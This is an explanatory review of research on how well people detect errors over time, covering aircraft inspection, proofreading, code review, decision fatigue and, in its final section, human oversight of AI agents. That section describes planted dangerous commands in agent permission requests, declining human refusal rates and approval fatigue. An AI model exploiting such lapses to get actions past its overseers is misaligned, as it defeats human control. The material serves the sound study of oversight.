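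Stopping a search a little early can noticeably increase the share of faults missed, even though each added second finds fewer faults than the last. An inspector who cuts the search from 60 seconds to 45 will miss 22 per cent of faults instead of 14.

Random search wastes time because the inspector keeps returning to places already checked. An inspector who made the same kind of glances but never looked at the same place twice would cover the whole surface in 30 seconds. Real inspectors probably fall somewhere in between, and interruptions make their search more random if they forget where they stopped. After the Delta accident, the NTSB suggested putting plastic markers in holes that the inspector had already checked and found sound, so that the inspector would have less to remember.

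Searching for longer cannot correct a poor decision. An inspector who recognises only 85 per cent of the faults they look at cannot have a hit rate above 85 per cent. See and colleagues report that Drury's combined model also worked well for airport baggage screening. Across 11 data sets, the correlation between the model's fit and the observed hits and false alarms was above 0.8 in all but one case.

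### Detection and crack length

Longer cracks are generally easier to find. Engineers plot the share of cracks that inspectors detect against crack length. This probability-of-detection curve starts low, climbs steeply and levels off, and engineers often summarise it by the length at which inspectors find 90 per cent of cracks. Airlines need such figures to schedule inspections, because a crack too short to find at one inspection must not reach breaking point before the next.

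The curves also show how far a clean result can be trusted. Published data put the chance of detecting a visible crack as long as the one in the Delta hub above 95 per cent, so an inspector who found nothing had good reason to think the hub was sound. A clean result on the Southwest blade was much weaker evidence that the blade was sound if the crack was still too short to detect.

If two inspections each find 90 per cent of cracks and their misses are independent, only one crack in 100 will escape both. But the misses may not be independent. According to the NTSB, the engine manufacturer's analysis indicated that the crack in the United disk would normally have been detectable at several inspections before the last one, although unusual metal around its origin may have made it harder to see. If inspectors routinely gave the bore only a quick look, they would all have tended to miss the same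 crack.

Inspectors will miss even a long crack if they never look at it. Researchers who tested aircraft inspectors therefore wanted the curves that plot the chance of detection against crack length to allow for some misses at every length. These misses are much like the lapses of attention that McCarley and Yamani measured in laboratory vigilance tasks.

### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

That test took place in a hangar in Albuquerque, where Sandia National Laboratories kept an ageing Boeing 737 for the FAA. Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten inspection tasks, according to the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Some tasks were on the aircraft, and in another the inspectors examined metal panels with cracks of known length extending from under the rivet heads.

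The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Faults present | Average share found | Lowest and highest inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks in the panels | 117 | 46% | 19% and 66% |
| Cracked brackets inside the fuselage roof | 24 | 70% | 50% and 88% |
| Other flaws on the aircraft | 64 | 41% | 16% and 53% |

These figures do not predict how often airlines miss dangerous cracks. Many of the cracks were shorter than the ones airlines rely on inspectors to find. But most of the 64 flaws on the aircraft were listed only because at least one inspector had found them, so the true share missed there was probably higher.

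Eleven of the twelve inspectors reached a 90 per cent detection rate at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches. The twelfth, Inspector 2, reached that rate at 0.91 inches. A typical eddy-current inspection of the same panels had reached it at about 0.10 inches.

Inspector 2 did poorly on the panels but found 34 of the 64 flaws on the aircraft, and no one found more. The FAA suggests that the artificial cracks in the panels did not look as this inspector expected. Inspector 9 found the most cracks in the panels but the fewest flaws on the aircraft. A test on one kind of fault may therefore be a poor predictor of how well someone will find another.

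False alarms varied even more. Inspectors 6 and 7 found 73 and 69 of the panel cracks, but Inspector 6 also flagged 40 of the 382 sound rivet sites, while Inspector 7 flagged only 2. The two seem to have differed mainly in how well they could tell cracked rivets from sound ones, since the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 1.6 for Inspector 6 and 2.8 for Inspector 7. The FAA interprets such differences as a sign that inspectors used different criteria, but a looser criterion alone should have led Inspector 6 to find many more cracks.

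The researchers then used video recordings to separate search from decision. They counted a search as successful if the inspector paused at a rivet and moved the torch or their head for a better view. The eleven inspectors with usable recordings paused at an average of 52 per cent of the cracked rivets, and reported a crack at about 84 per cent of those. Search was therefore the bigger problem for most of them, but Inspector 2 mainly failed at decisions. The method may exaggerate search failures, because an inspector who saw a mark and dismissed it at once would not have paused.

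Crack length mattered much less on the aircraft than on the panels. Inspectors found half of the panel cracks that were about 0.13 inches long. For the assorted cracks on the aircraft, the same calculation gave a length of 4.5 inches, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 72 inches, so length was almost useless for predicting which cracks they would find. One crack in a bulkhead was at least 8 inches long, but a fixture hid most of it. Only five of the twelve inspectors reported it, even though their instructions described a typical crack at that spot.

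Finding one fault also seems to have affected the search for others. All twelve inspectors reported a frame that had broken in two. Only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break, and only four reported one in the attachment below it. This resembles satisfaction of search, but at least one inspector stopped looking on purpose, reasoning that mechanics would have to repair the whole frame anyway.

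### Error rates in industry

The usual estimate that inspectors make errors on 20 to 30 per cent of items or faults covers very different tasks. The nuclear weapons inspectors in See's study missed a smaller share of defective parts than this but wrongly rejected a larger share of good ones. See and colleagues cite research in which penetrant testing, the method used in the United and Delta inspections, found only about half of the defects.

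Some factories now produce about one faulty item in a million. At that rate human inspection becomes ineffective, and manufacturers look instead for signs that the process is drifting, such as a change in the average size of a part. They can then correct the machine even if they haven't found any faulty items.

### Time on task and the other causes

Judi See reviewed the research for Sandia in *Visual inspection* (2012). A table that See and colleagues drew from the review lists 40 factors that affect inspectors. They include vigilance, shift length and time of day, as well as lighting, noise, instructions and social pressure. The table does not rank them, but the review names training, procedures and equipment as the main ways to improve inspection.

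The most visible variation in the Boeing experiment was between inspectors. The best and worst differed by at least 37 percentage points on each of the three tasks in the table. In Teichner's laboratory studies, the average loss over a watch was about 10 points. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a decline of that size would be hard to detect among the differences between inspectors.

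These differences are hard to predict. In a companion experiment, 12 inspectors and 12 other maintenance workers searched similar panels. Those who did better on a test of peripheral vision tended to find more cracks, with a correlation of 0.61. With only 24 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. In baggage screening, where Sandia researchers have tested more than 1,000 officers, See and colleagues report that no test or group of tests has explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

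Experience made a modest difference in the companion experiment, where inspectors found 50 per cent of the cracks and the other workers found 45 per cent. Knowing what to look for may matter more than general experience. In the main experiment, the first six inspectors started with a large panel with few cracks and worked very slowly because they weren't sure what the cracks would look like. They tended to speed up after seeing their first large one. Nearly all the inspectors found the cracks in known trouble spots on this type of aircraft, and several predicted them before looking.

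Instructions can pass on some of that knowledge. In the Boeing experiment, some inspectors used the written instructions only to see which area to inspect, while others used them to decide where cracks were likely, and the FAA links this difference to performance. In a later study, *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, Wenner and Spencer gave 42 inspectors different versions of the instructions for six areas of a Boeing 737. The time they took and the number of faults they found still varied widely.

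Brighter room lighting barely helped. People found 45 to 48 per cent of cracks in dim light and 49 per cent in light ten times as bright, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also holding bright torches a few inches from the metal, so the result does not show that inspectors can work without good light. The panels were bare and at eye level, and dirty or awkwardly placed parts might need better lighting.

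The effect of the time allowed is harder to judge from these data. Inspector 5 spent 95 minutes on the panels and found 57 cracks, while Inspector 7 found 69 in 30 minutes. Time did not predict performance on the panels overall, though inspectors who took longer across all the tasks tended to do better. Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes a study of simulated inspections that also found no link between speed and accuracy. These findings are consistent with the search formula, in which more time always helps the same inspector, because people search at different speeds and a slow inspector may need the extra time.

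Inspectors may miss an even larger share of cracks in ordinary work than they did in the Boeing experiment. The inspectors in the experiment knew that observers were filming them, and they came across cracks far more often than the Delta inspector did, so the low-prevalence effect should have been weaker.

No study here measures how much of an inspector's error comes from time on task. The most direct evidence is the eddy-current study that the NTSB cited, which found no effect of time on task. See and colleagues repeat a 2002 recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours. An inspector could finish even a slow fan hub within that limit, but in Teichner's studies nearly all of the usual decline in vigilance happened within 35 minutes. If the same decline occurs in a hangar, a two-hour limit would come too late to prevent most of it.

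A small experiment would probably not settle whether regular breaks help inspectors. The FAA calculated that a second group of twelve inspectors would count as reliably better or worse than the first only if its typical 90 per cent crack length was at least 27 per cent shorter or 37 per cent longer. A study that gave one such group regular breaks and the other none could easily miss a smaller but still important benefit.

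## Accuracy over time in proofreading, code review and repeated judgment

A proofreader can look straight at a wrong word and miss the error, because the word is spelled correctly and is wrong only in context. Reviewers of code and case files have the same difficulty, whereas an aircraft inspector who looks at the right rivet in good light can often see the crack. But because the errors stay in view, Broadbent's rule predicts that proofreaders and reviewers will not miss more of them as time goes on.

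### Errors of spelling and errors of meaning

In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 48 people four passages of about 350 words, each with 24 errors to find and correct. A third of the errors were misspellings, such as "graeter", and a third were grammar or punctuation mistakes. The rest changed the meaning, usually with a correctly spelled word, as in a description of a mountain where snow "is never building up" and therefore slides downhill.

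In two of the four passages, people found and corrected 76 per cent of the misspellings, 63 per cent of the grammatical errors and 39 per cent of the errors of meaning. Shafto highlighted the errors in the other two, and overall accuracy rose from 59 to 83 per cent. More than half of the failures seem to have come from not noticing an error, rather than from not knowing how to correct it.

Shafto explains that readers recognise a misspelling almost automatically, because it lies within a single word, but have to combine several words to notice an error of grammar or meaning. In earlier experiments that Shafto cites, background noise made people worse at finding errors of grammar and meaning but not misspellings. If attention weakens during a long session, readers should therefore start to miss errors of meaning before they miss misspellings.

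Some misspellings are also easier to see than others. In a 1987 experiment by Creed and colleagues, students looked for wrong letters on a computer screen. They found an average of 4.9 when the wrong letter looked quite different from the right one and 3.8 when the two looked alike, according to *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022), a review of studies that compared paper with screens.

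### Familiar text

Experiments have found that people proofread better when they already know the text, although writers are often told that they know their own work too well to proofread it. In 1983 Levy reported that people with limited time found more misspellings in familiar passages than in new ones. *Proofreading familiar text* describes further experiments that removed a possible flaw in that work, and people again found errors faster and more accurately in familiar text. The paper's explanation is that familiarity makes reading more efficient, not that readers stop attending to the letters or the meaning.

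The readers in these experiments were familiar with the passages but had not written them. Writers may read what they meant to say instead of what is on the page, which is a different problem from having read the page before. So the experiments don't show that writers can safely check their own work, but they give no reason to think that reviewers will miss more errors on a second reading of someone else's.

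### Six hours of proofreading

In 1984, Gould and Grischkowsky had 24 clerk-typists proofread articles for six one-hour periods, both on paper and on a screen. The articles had about one misspelling in every 150 words. In 1987, Wilkinson and Robinshaw had 24 people proofread for 50 minutes, with an error roughly every 95 words. The table gives Vitello's estimates, based on the published graphs, of the share of errors missed in each period.

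| Period | Gould, paper (hours) | Gould, screen (hours) | Wilkinson, paper (ten minutes) | Wilkinson, screen (ten minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 2nd | 30% | 30% | 25% | 33% |
| 3rd | 30% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| 4th | 30% | 35% | 22% | 30% |
| 5th | 30% | 30% | 25% | 38% |
| 6th | 30% | 35% | | |

When reading on paper, the typists missed about as many errors in the sixth hour as in the first, although they were reading slightly faster by then. The study was large enough to detect a substantial decline in accuracy if there had been one. Each typist, reading about 205 words a minute for 45 minutes, would have met about 60 errors an hour, and the whole group nearly 1,500. But the texts lasted 45 minutes each, so the typists probably had some time off in every hour. The result is therefore better evidence about fatigue over a working day than about six hours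 of reading without a break.

Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers also stayed accurate over time on paper, but on the screen they missed more errors as time went on. The screen showed light green letters on a darker green background, and readers using it sped up from about 110 to 125 lines per ten minutes. Either eyestrain or haste could explain the extra misses. Modern screens are much easier to read. In a 2016 experiment by Köpper and colleagues, people proofread 21 short texts for three minutes each, about an hour in all, and were no less accurate on a laptop than on paper.

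Both older studies tested mainly misspellings and typing errors, which readers notice most easily, so they can't show how well people would find errors of meaning in the sixth hour.

### The limit of 200 to 400 lines

In code review, programmers read each other's changes before adding them to the main program. A common rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The rule comes from a study at Cisco by Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is the company's own summary of the study. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers used the tool for 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and that the developers reviewed it without meetings or printouts.

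Smart Bear judged the reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. Density fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines, and it was also low when reviewers went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The company concluded that reviewers become less effective when they have too much code to read or read it too fast.

Defect density measures the defects found per thousand lines, not the share of defects that reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. It also tends to fall with size for arithmetical reasons. If every review found two defects, a 100-line review would have a density of 20 per thousand lines and a 1,000-line review would have a density of 2. The graph would look the same whether reviewers found only two defects in a long change because they lost patience or because much of the change was simple, repetitive code with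 little wrong in it.

Smart Bear attributed low defect counts to missed defects in long reviews, but to cleaner code in reviews where the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer. These annotated reviews, about 15 per cent of the total, found hardly any defects. The company considered whether the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After looking through 300 annotated reviews, it decided instead that authors had found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. Both explanations may be right, but the company did not report a similar check of the long reviews.

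The time limit has even less evidence behind it. Smart Bear calculated it by dividing a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, which gives one hour. The same article also calls 200 lines a good limit and recommends speeds below 300 to 500 lines an hour, so its figures could give anything from 24 to 80 minutes. It also says that performance in any concentrated work is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, but cites no study.

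The calculation also applies only to a single change, so it can't show what happens when a reviewer finishes one change and spends a second hour on another. Yet Jack Ganssle, reviewing Smart Bear's book about the study, writes that effectiveness "plummets" after about an hour because "we get tired". The published summary does not support treating the limit as a finding about fatigue.

Short reviews at a moderate pace may still be good practice. The formula for random search also implies that someone who hurries will miss more. But the Cisco study is very weak evidence about how many hours a day a person can review code.

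### The order of files

An experiment with planted bugs gives better evidence that detection falls within a review. Review tools such as GitHub normally list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues put two bugs in different files and varied the order in which 106 participants saw them. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that people were 64 per cent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent less time on later files.

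File position mattered for only one of the two bugs, which was a failure to handle an unusual case. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs took different amounts of mental effort to find. That fits the proofreading evidence, in which distraction interferes more with finding errors that require more thought.

Fatigue is not the only possible cause. The shorter time on later files suggests that reviewers became willing to stop searching sooner as they went down the list. Some may also have searched less carefully after finding the first bug in a file, an effect known as satisfaction of search.

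Rahman and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes, from 182 software projects. The share of files later involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7 per cent for those in first position to 61.5 per cent for those in 30th position.

This is a small difference on a crude measure, since more than half of the files were later involved in a bug fix, whatever their position in the list. Requests averaged only 2.3 files, so the figure for 30th place must come from a few unusually large requests. Alphabetical order also groups files by folder, so early and late files may contain different kinds of code. Reviewers don't always follow the list either, and Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6 per cent of them departed from it.

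Request size had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file in a request lowered the odds that a given file would get a comment by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, a file in a ten-file request has about half the odds of a comment that it would have in a two-file request. But files with comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that already has problems. A manager therefore can't use the number of comments to judge how many bugs a review has caught.

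### Missed errors, leniency and the default option

Suppose a reviewer sends back 10 of 100 contracts in the morning and 5 of 100 in the late afternoon. The afternoon's contracts may have been better, or the reviewer may have overlooked some faulty clauses. The reviewer may also have noticed the faults but, working faster and more leniently by then, let them pass. Or the reviewer may have stopped weighing doubtful cases and given the usual answer, which in most offices is to approve. In an office that normally sends doubtful contracts back, the same habit would produce more rejections.

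The number of contracts sent back can't distinguish between these possibilities. Testing the reviewer on contracts with known errors would at least show whether they were letting more errors through, and having them note every doubt, even dismissed ones, would help show why. Such tests are rare. Of the studies in this section, only the proofreading experiments and the file-order experiment used known errors, and only Gould and Grischkowsky counted misses hour by hour.

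Most research on decision fatigue is about the default option. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, define decision fatigue as a gradual move towards decisions that take less mental effort. For a doctor, the easier decision may be to write a prescription. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in a shift, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day.

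Researchers have attributed both fewer recommendations for surgery and higher urgency ratings by nurses to decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that the theory seldom predicts which way decisions should shift but can easily be used to explain almost any shift afterwards. Few of the earlier researchers had registered their predictions before looking at the data.

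### The Israeli parole rulings

In the best-known study of decision fatigue, published in 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 per cent. The researchers suggested that judges tired by a run of decisions fall back on the status quo, which is to keep the prisoner in prison.

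This argument requires the order of cases to be more or less random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took legal representation into account.

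In 2016 Andreas Glöckner raised a different objection. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, and a judge who expects a break soon may avoid starting a case that looks long. Suppose half the cases are quick and 30 per cent of them succeed, while the other half are slow and 80 per cent of them succeed. Judges who take both kinds will grant 55 per cent of requests. If they take only quick cases just before a break, the rate will fall to 30 per cent even if they are not tired. Accounting for lawyers would not remove this effect.

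Glöckner concluded from simulations that the original study had probably overestimated the effect, not that there was none. Andersson and colleagues also describe the debate as mainly about the effect's size. They mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results. Even if tiredness caused the whole drop, it would show that judges became more likely to refuse release, not that they made more mistakes, since nobody knows which prisoners they should have released.

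### Larger field tests

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One analysed 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, which can be checked against the actual results. As analysts issued more forecasts in a day, their forecasts became less accurate and they relied more on mental shortcuts. However, analysts can choose which company to deal with first, and they may leave the ones they know least about until last, which could also make later forecasts less accurate.

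To avoid problems with the order of cases, Andersson and colleagues studied specialist nurses on Sweden's 1177 telephone service, who receive calls in practically random order. The nurses use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and give higher ratings overall, and registered these predictions before seeing the data on 231,076 calls.

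The most useful comparison comes from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and both took calls from the same queue. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about 40 minutes and handled 4.

The two groups made very similar decisions. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 1.07 times as high among the morning nurses as among the afternoon nurses (95 per cent credible interval 0.94 to 1.20). If the afternoon nurses chose it in 48 per cent of calls, the morning nurses would have chosen it in about 50 per cent, or 53 per cent at the top of the interval. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval that just included zero. In a second comparison, ratings before and after breaks differed slightly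 in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Andersson and colleagues calculate that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. That figure is misleading for the urgency ratings in the overlapping shifts, because it depends on which effect sizes are assumed to be plausible beforehand, and they treated a difference of 10 points as quite plausible on a scale only 4 points long. If they had assumed effects of about the size the study was designed to detect, the same result would favor neither hypothesis by much.

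The intervals are a better guide. They rule out an effect half as large as one reported from an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40 to 20 per cent over half a day, but they do not rule out a small effect. They are wider than the number of calls might suggest because the main tests used fewer than 10,000 of them.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at six in the evening and 21.1 per cent around midnight. People who call at midnight are probably more seriously ill on average than those who call at eight in the morning, so the increase is not necessarily a sign of decision fatigue.

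The nurses' work was also less continuous than proofreading. They handled about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with nearly five minutes between calls, including the time to write up each case. The researchers did not compare the ratings with what turned out to be wrong with the callers, so tired nurses could have missed serious illnesses more often without any change in their average rating.

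## What has been measured about people monitoring automation and AI

The Swedish nurses had to judge every call themselves. Someone who supervises an automated system only has to notice its errors, which may be rare. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine poorly because it has usually been right. Psychologists measured it in flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers have recently begun to test people who check the work of AI systems.

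Some of these studies count how many known errors people detect, which is the only one of the measures here that gives a hit rate. Others record behaviour, such as how often people approve a request, or collect people's own reports of how carefully they checked and how tired they felt.

### Automation complacency

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency. Participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice and correct themselves.

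For some people the automated system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People with the changing system detected 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 per cent for people with a steady system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Steady reliability led to poor monitoring even at the lower level, where the system missed 44 per cent of malfunctions. But in a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected the system's failures very well, whether or not its reliability was steady. Complacency in this simulator therefore depended on having other work to do. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, missed more double jumps over time even when watching the clock was their only task.

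Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) looked at time on task more directly. The automation failed only once in a half-hour session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. When people also had other tasks, fewer noticed a late failure than an early one. Because each session had only one failure, people couldn't learn from earlier failures how often to expect one. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and each gave a single yes-or-no result.

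In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from the edge of the display to the centre, and people still monitored a steady system poorly, so the gauges' position was not the main problem. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, arises when several tasks compete for attention, and cannot be removed by practice alone.

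Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with three tasks can't watch one gauge all the time, and it makes sense to check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that people checked less often than they should have. This matters for deciding whether to blame the operator, though failures are missed in both cases.

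### Automation bias and AI cues

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. A complacent reviewer may never open the file, while one with automation bias may read it, notice something odd and trust the machine anyway. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and a missed error often looks the same in either case.

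Melina Kunar measured how automated cues help and hinder searches for rare cancers. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), she reports that correct cues help people find cancers, but that people also over-rely on the cues. When the computer fails to mark a cancer, people miss more than they would without it, and when it marks healthy tissue, they raise more false alarms. The experimenters know which images contain a cancer, so they can measure detection.

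Cues can improve detection overall even when people rely on them too much. Suppose people find 70 per cent of cancers unaided. With cues, they find 95 per cent of the cancers that the computer marks and 50 per cent of those it leaves unmarked. If the computer marks nine cancers in ten, they will find about 90 per cent in all. Detection falls only for the cancers that the computer misses, where a human check is most needed.

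People also defer to AI when there is no correct answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked through a dataset with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

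This result would be expected if the agent had settled 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts had made the rest independently. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Because both options were reasonable, the trial measured behaviour rather than detection. Some analysts may have found the arguments persuasive, which is a legitimate reason to agree. Still, the trial shows that an expert's signature on an analysis is weak evidence of independent judgment.

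### Programmers and hidden defects

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats error detection as one of several forms of human oversight, and states that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. The most detailed recent experiment on detection is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026).

The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry and when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only afterwards. One person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". These self-reports leave out any lapses that people never noticed.

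The researchers then gave 36 people who knew Python six short tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the fault. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. The rate ranged from 8 per cent for one defect to 75 per cent for the billing error, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The rate also rose with experience, from 17 per cent for beginners to 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

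Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they failed to recognise the defect. In Drury's terms, search failed far more often than decision. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither would necessarily have shown that refunds were missing.

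In 79 per cent of cases where a defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects.

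Detection rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, which participants did after seeing their results for the first half. Any loss from time on task was smaller than the gain from practice and feedback. However, the tasks with hidden defects took only about 6 to 10 minutes each on average, so the session provides little evidence about detection over a whole afternoon of review.

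Seeing a failure may also have made people more watchful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues regard it as suggestive.

Participants in this experiment missed most of the hidden defects even though two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so the rarity of errors can't explain the misses.

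### Dangerous commands among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger study that comes closer to measuring a decline. In it, 1,053 paid participants used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks permission before it runs commands on the user's computer. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved.

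The command was refused by 143 people, or 13.6 per cent. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate stayed level as sessions grew longer.

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is the closest thing to a measured decline in people's detection of an AI agent's errors. But each person saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also seen 50 presumably harmless requests in a row and may have learned to expect only harmless ones, much as Craig proposed for long watches. Anthropic counted requests rather than minutes, so the figures can't be converted into hours.

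The cause of the drop is unclear too, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Suppose they refused 3 per cent of them early on, the share of requests that ordinary users refuse. If they then became more reluctant to refuse anything, and this rate fell to about 0.5 per cent, the signal detection formulas predict the same fall in hits with no loss of sensitivity (d′). Testers who had stopped reading the requests could produce similar figures.

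The low rate at the start, 13.6 per cent, is not reassuring, but it may not carry over to developers whose own work is at risk. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment made for the study, and nobody had told them that the study was about dangerous commands. They might have been more careful with their own files. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated checker.

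People do much better when they are looking for threats and threats are common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a developer's browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them over more than 40,000 plays. Misses rose near the end of each game. As the developer points out, players may have been rushing to beat the clock, and a game this short provides little evidence about fatigue.

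### How often users approve requests

Companies can also observe people doing their ordinary work, without planted errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's figure in August was 97 per cent.

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of this. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own programming agent approves about 99 per cent of the actions it examines. The two companies' agents may ask about different things, but a careful reviewer could still approve 97 per cent of requests.

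Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the rejection rates for plans and commands measure different judgments.

About a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission requests switched off, so users have no request in which to catch a dangerous command. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises steadily as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

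If people review fewer of an agent's actions over time, the cause could be complacency, since the agent has usually been right. It could also be well-founded trust, or a change in the kind of work people give the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds another possible explanation: the software asks for approval of every action by default, and people take a while to change the settings to suit them. Approval logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't record which of the approved actions were mistakes.

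### Workload and mental strain

Checking an AI's work takes effort of its own. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to people still having to understand the code while also comparing it with what the AI told them.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse for writing code. In an experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks, AI assistance reduced workload, saved time and improved accuracy. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the amount of checking and repair people had to do partly accounted for the rise. The different tasks may explain why the two studies disagree about workload. Neither result measures how many AI errors people missed.

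The largest survey on the subject is a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 full-time American workers. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) link heavy use or constant monitoring of AI to mental fatigue. According to Fortune's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026), a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload.

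Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the main question was whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive "use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their capacity. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said yes. The question includes the cause along with the symptom and does not separate oversight from other kinds of use, and a yes could mean the person had felt this fatigue only once.

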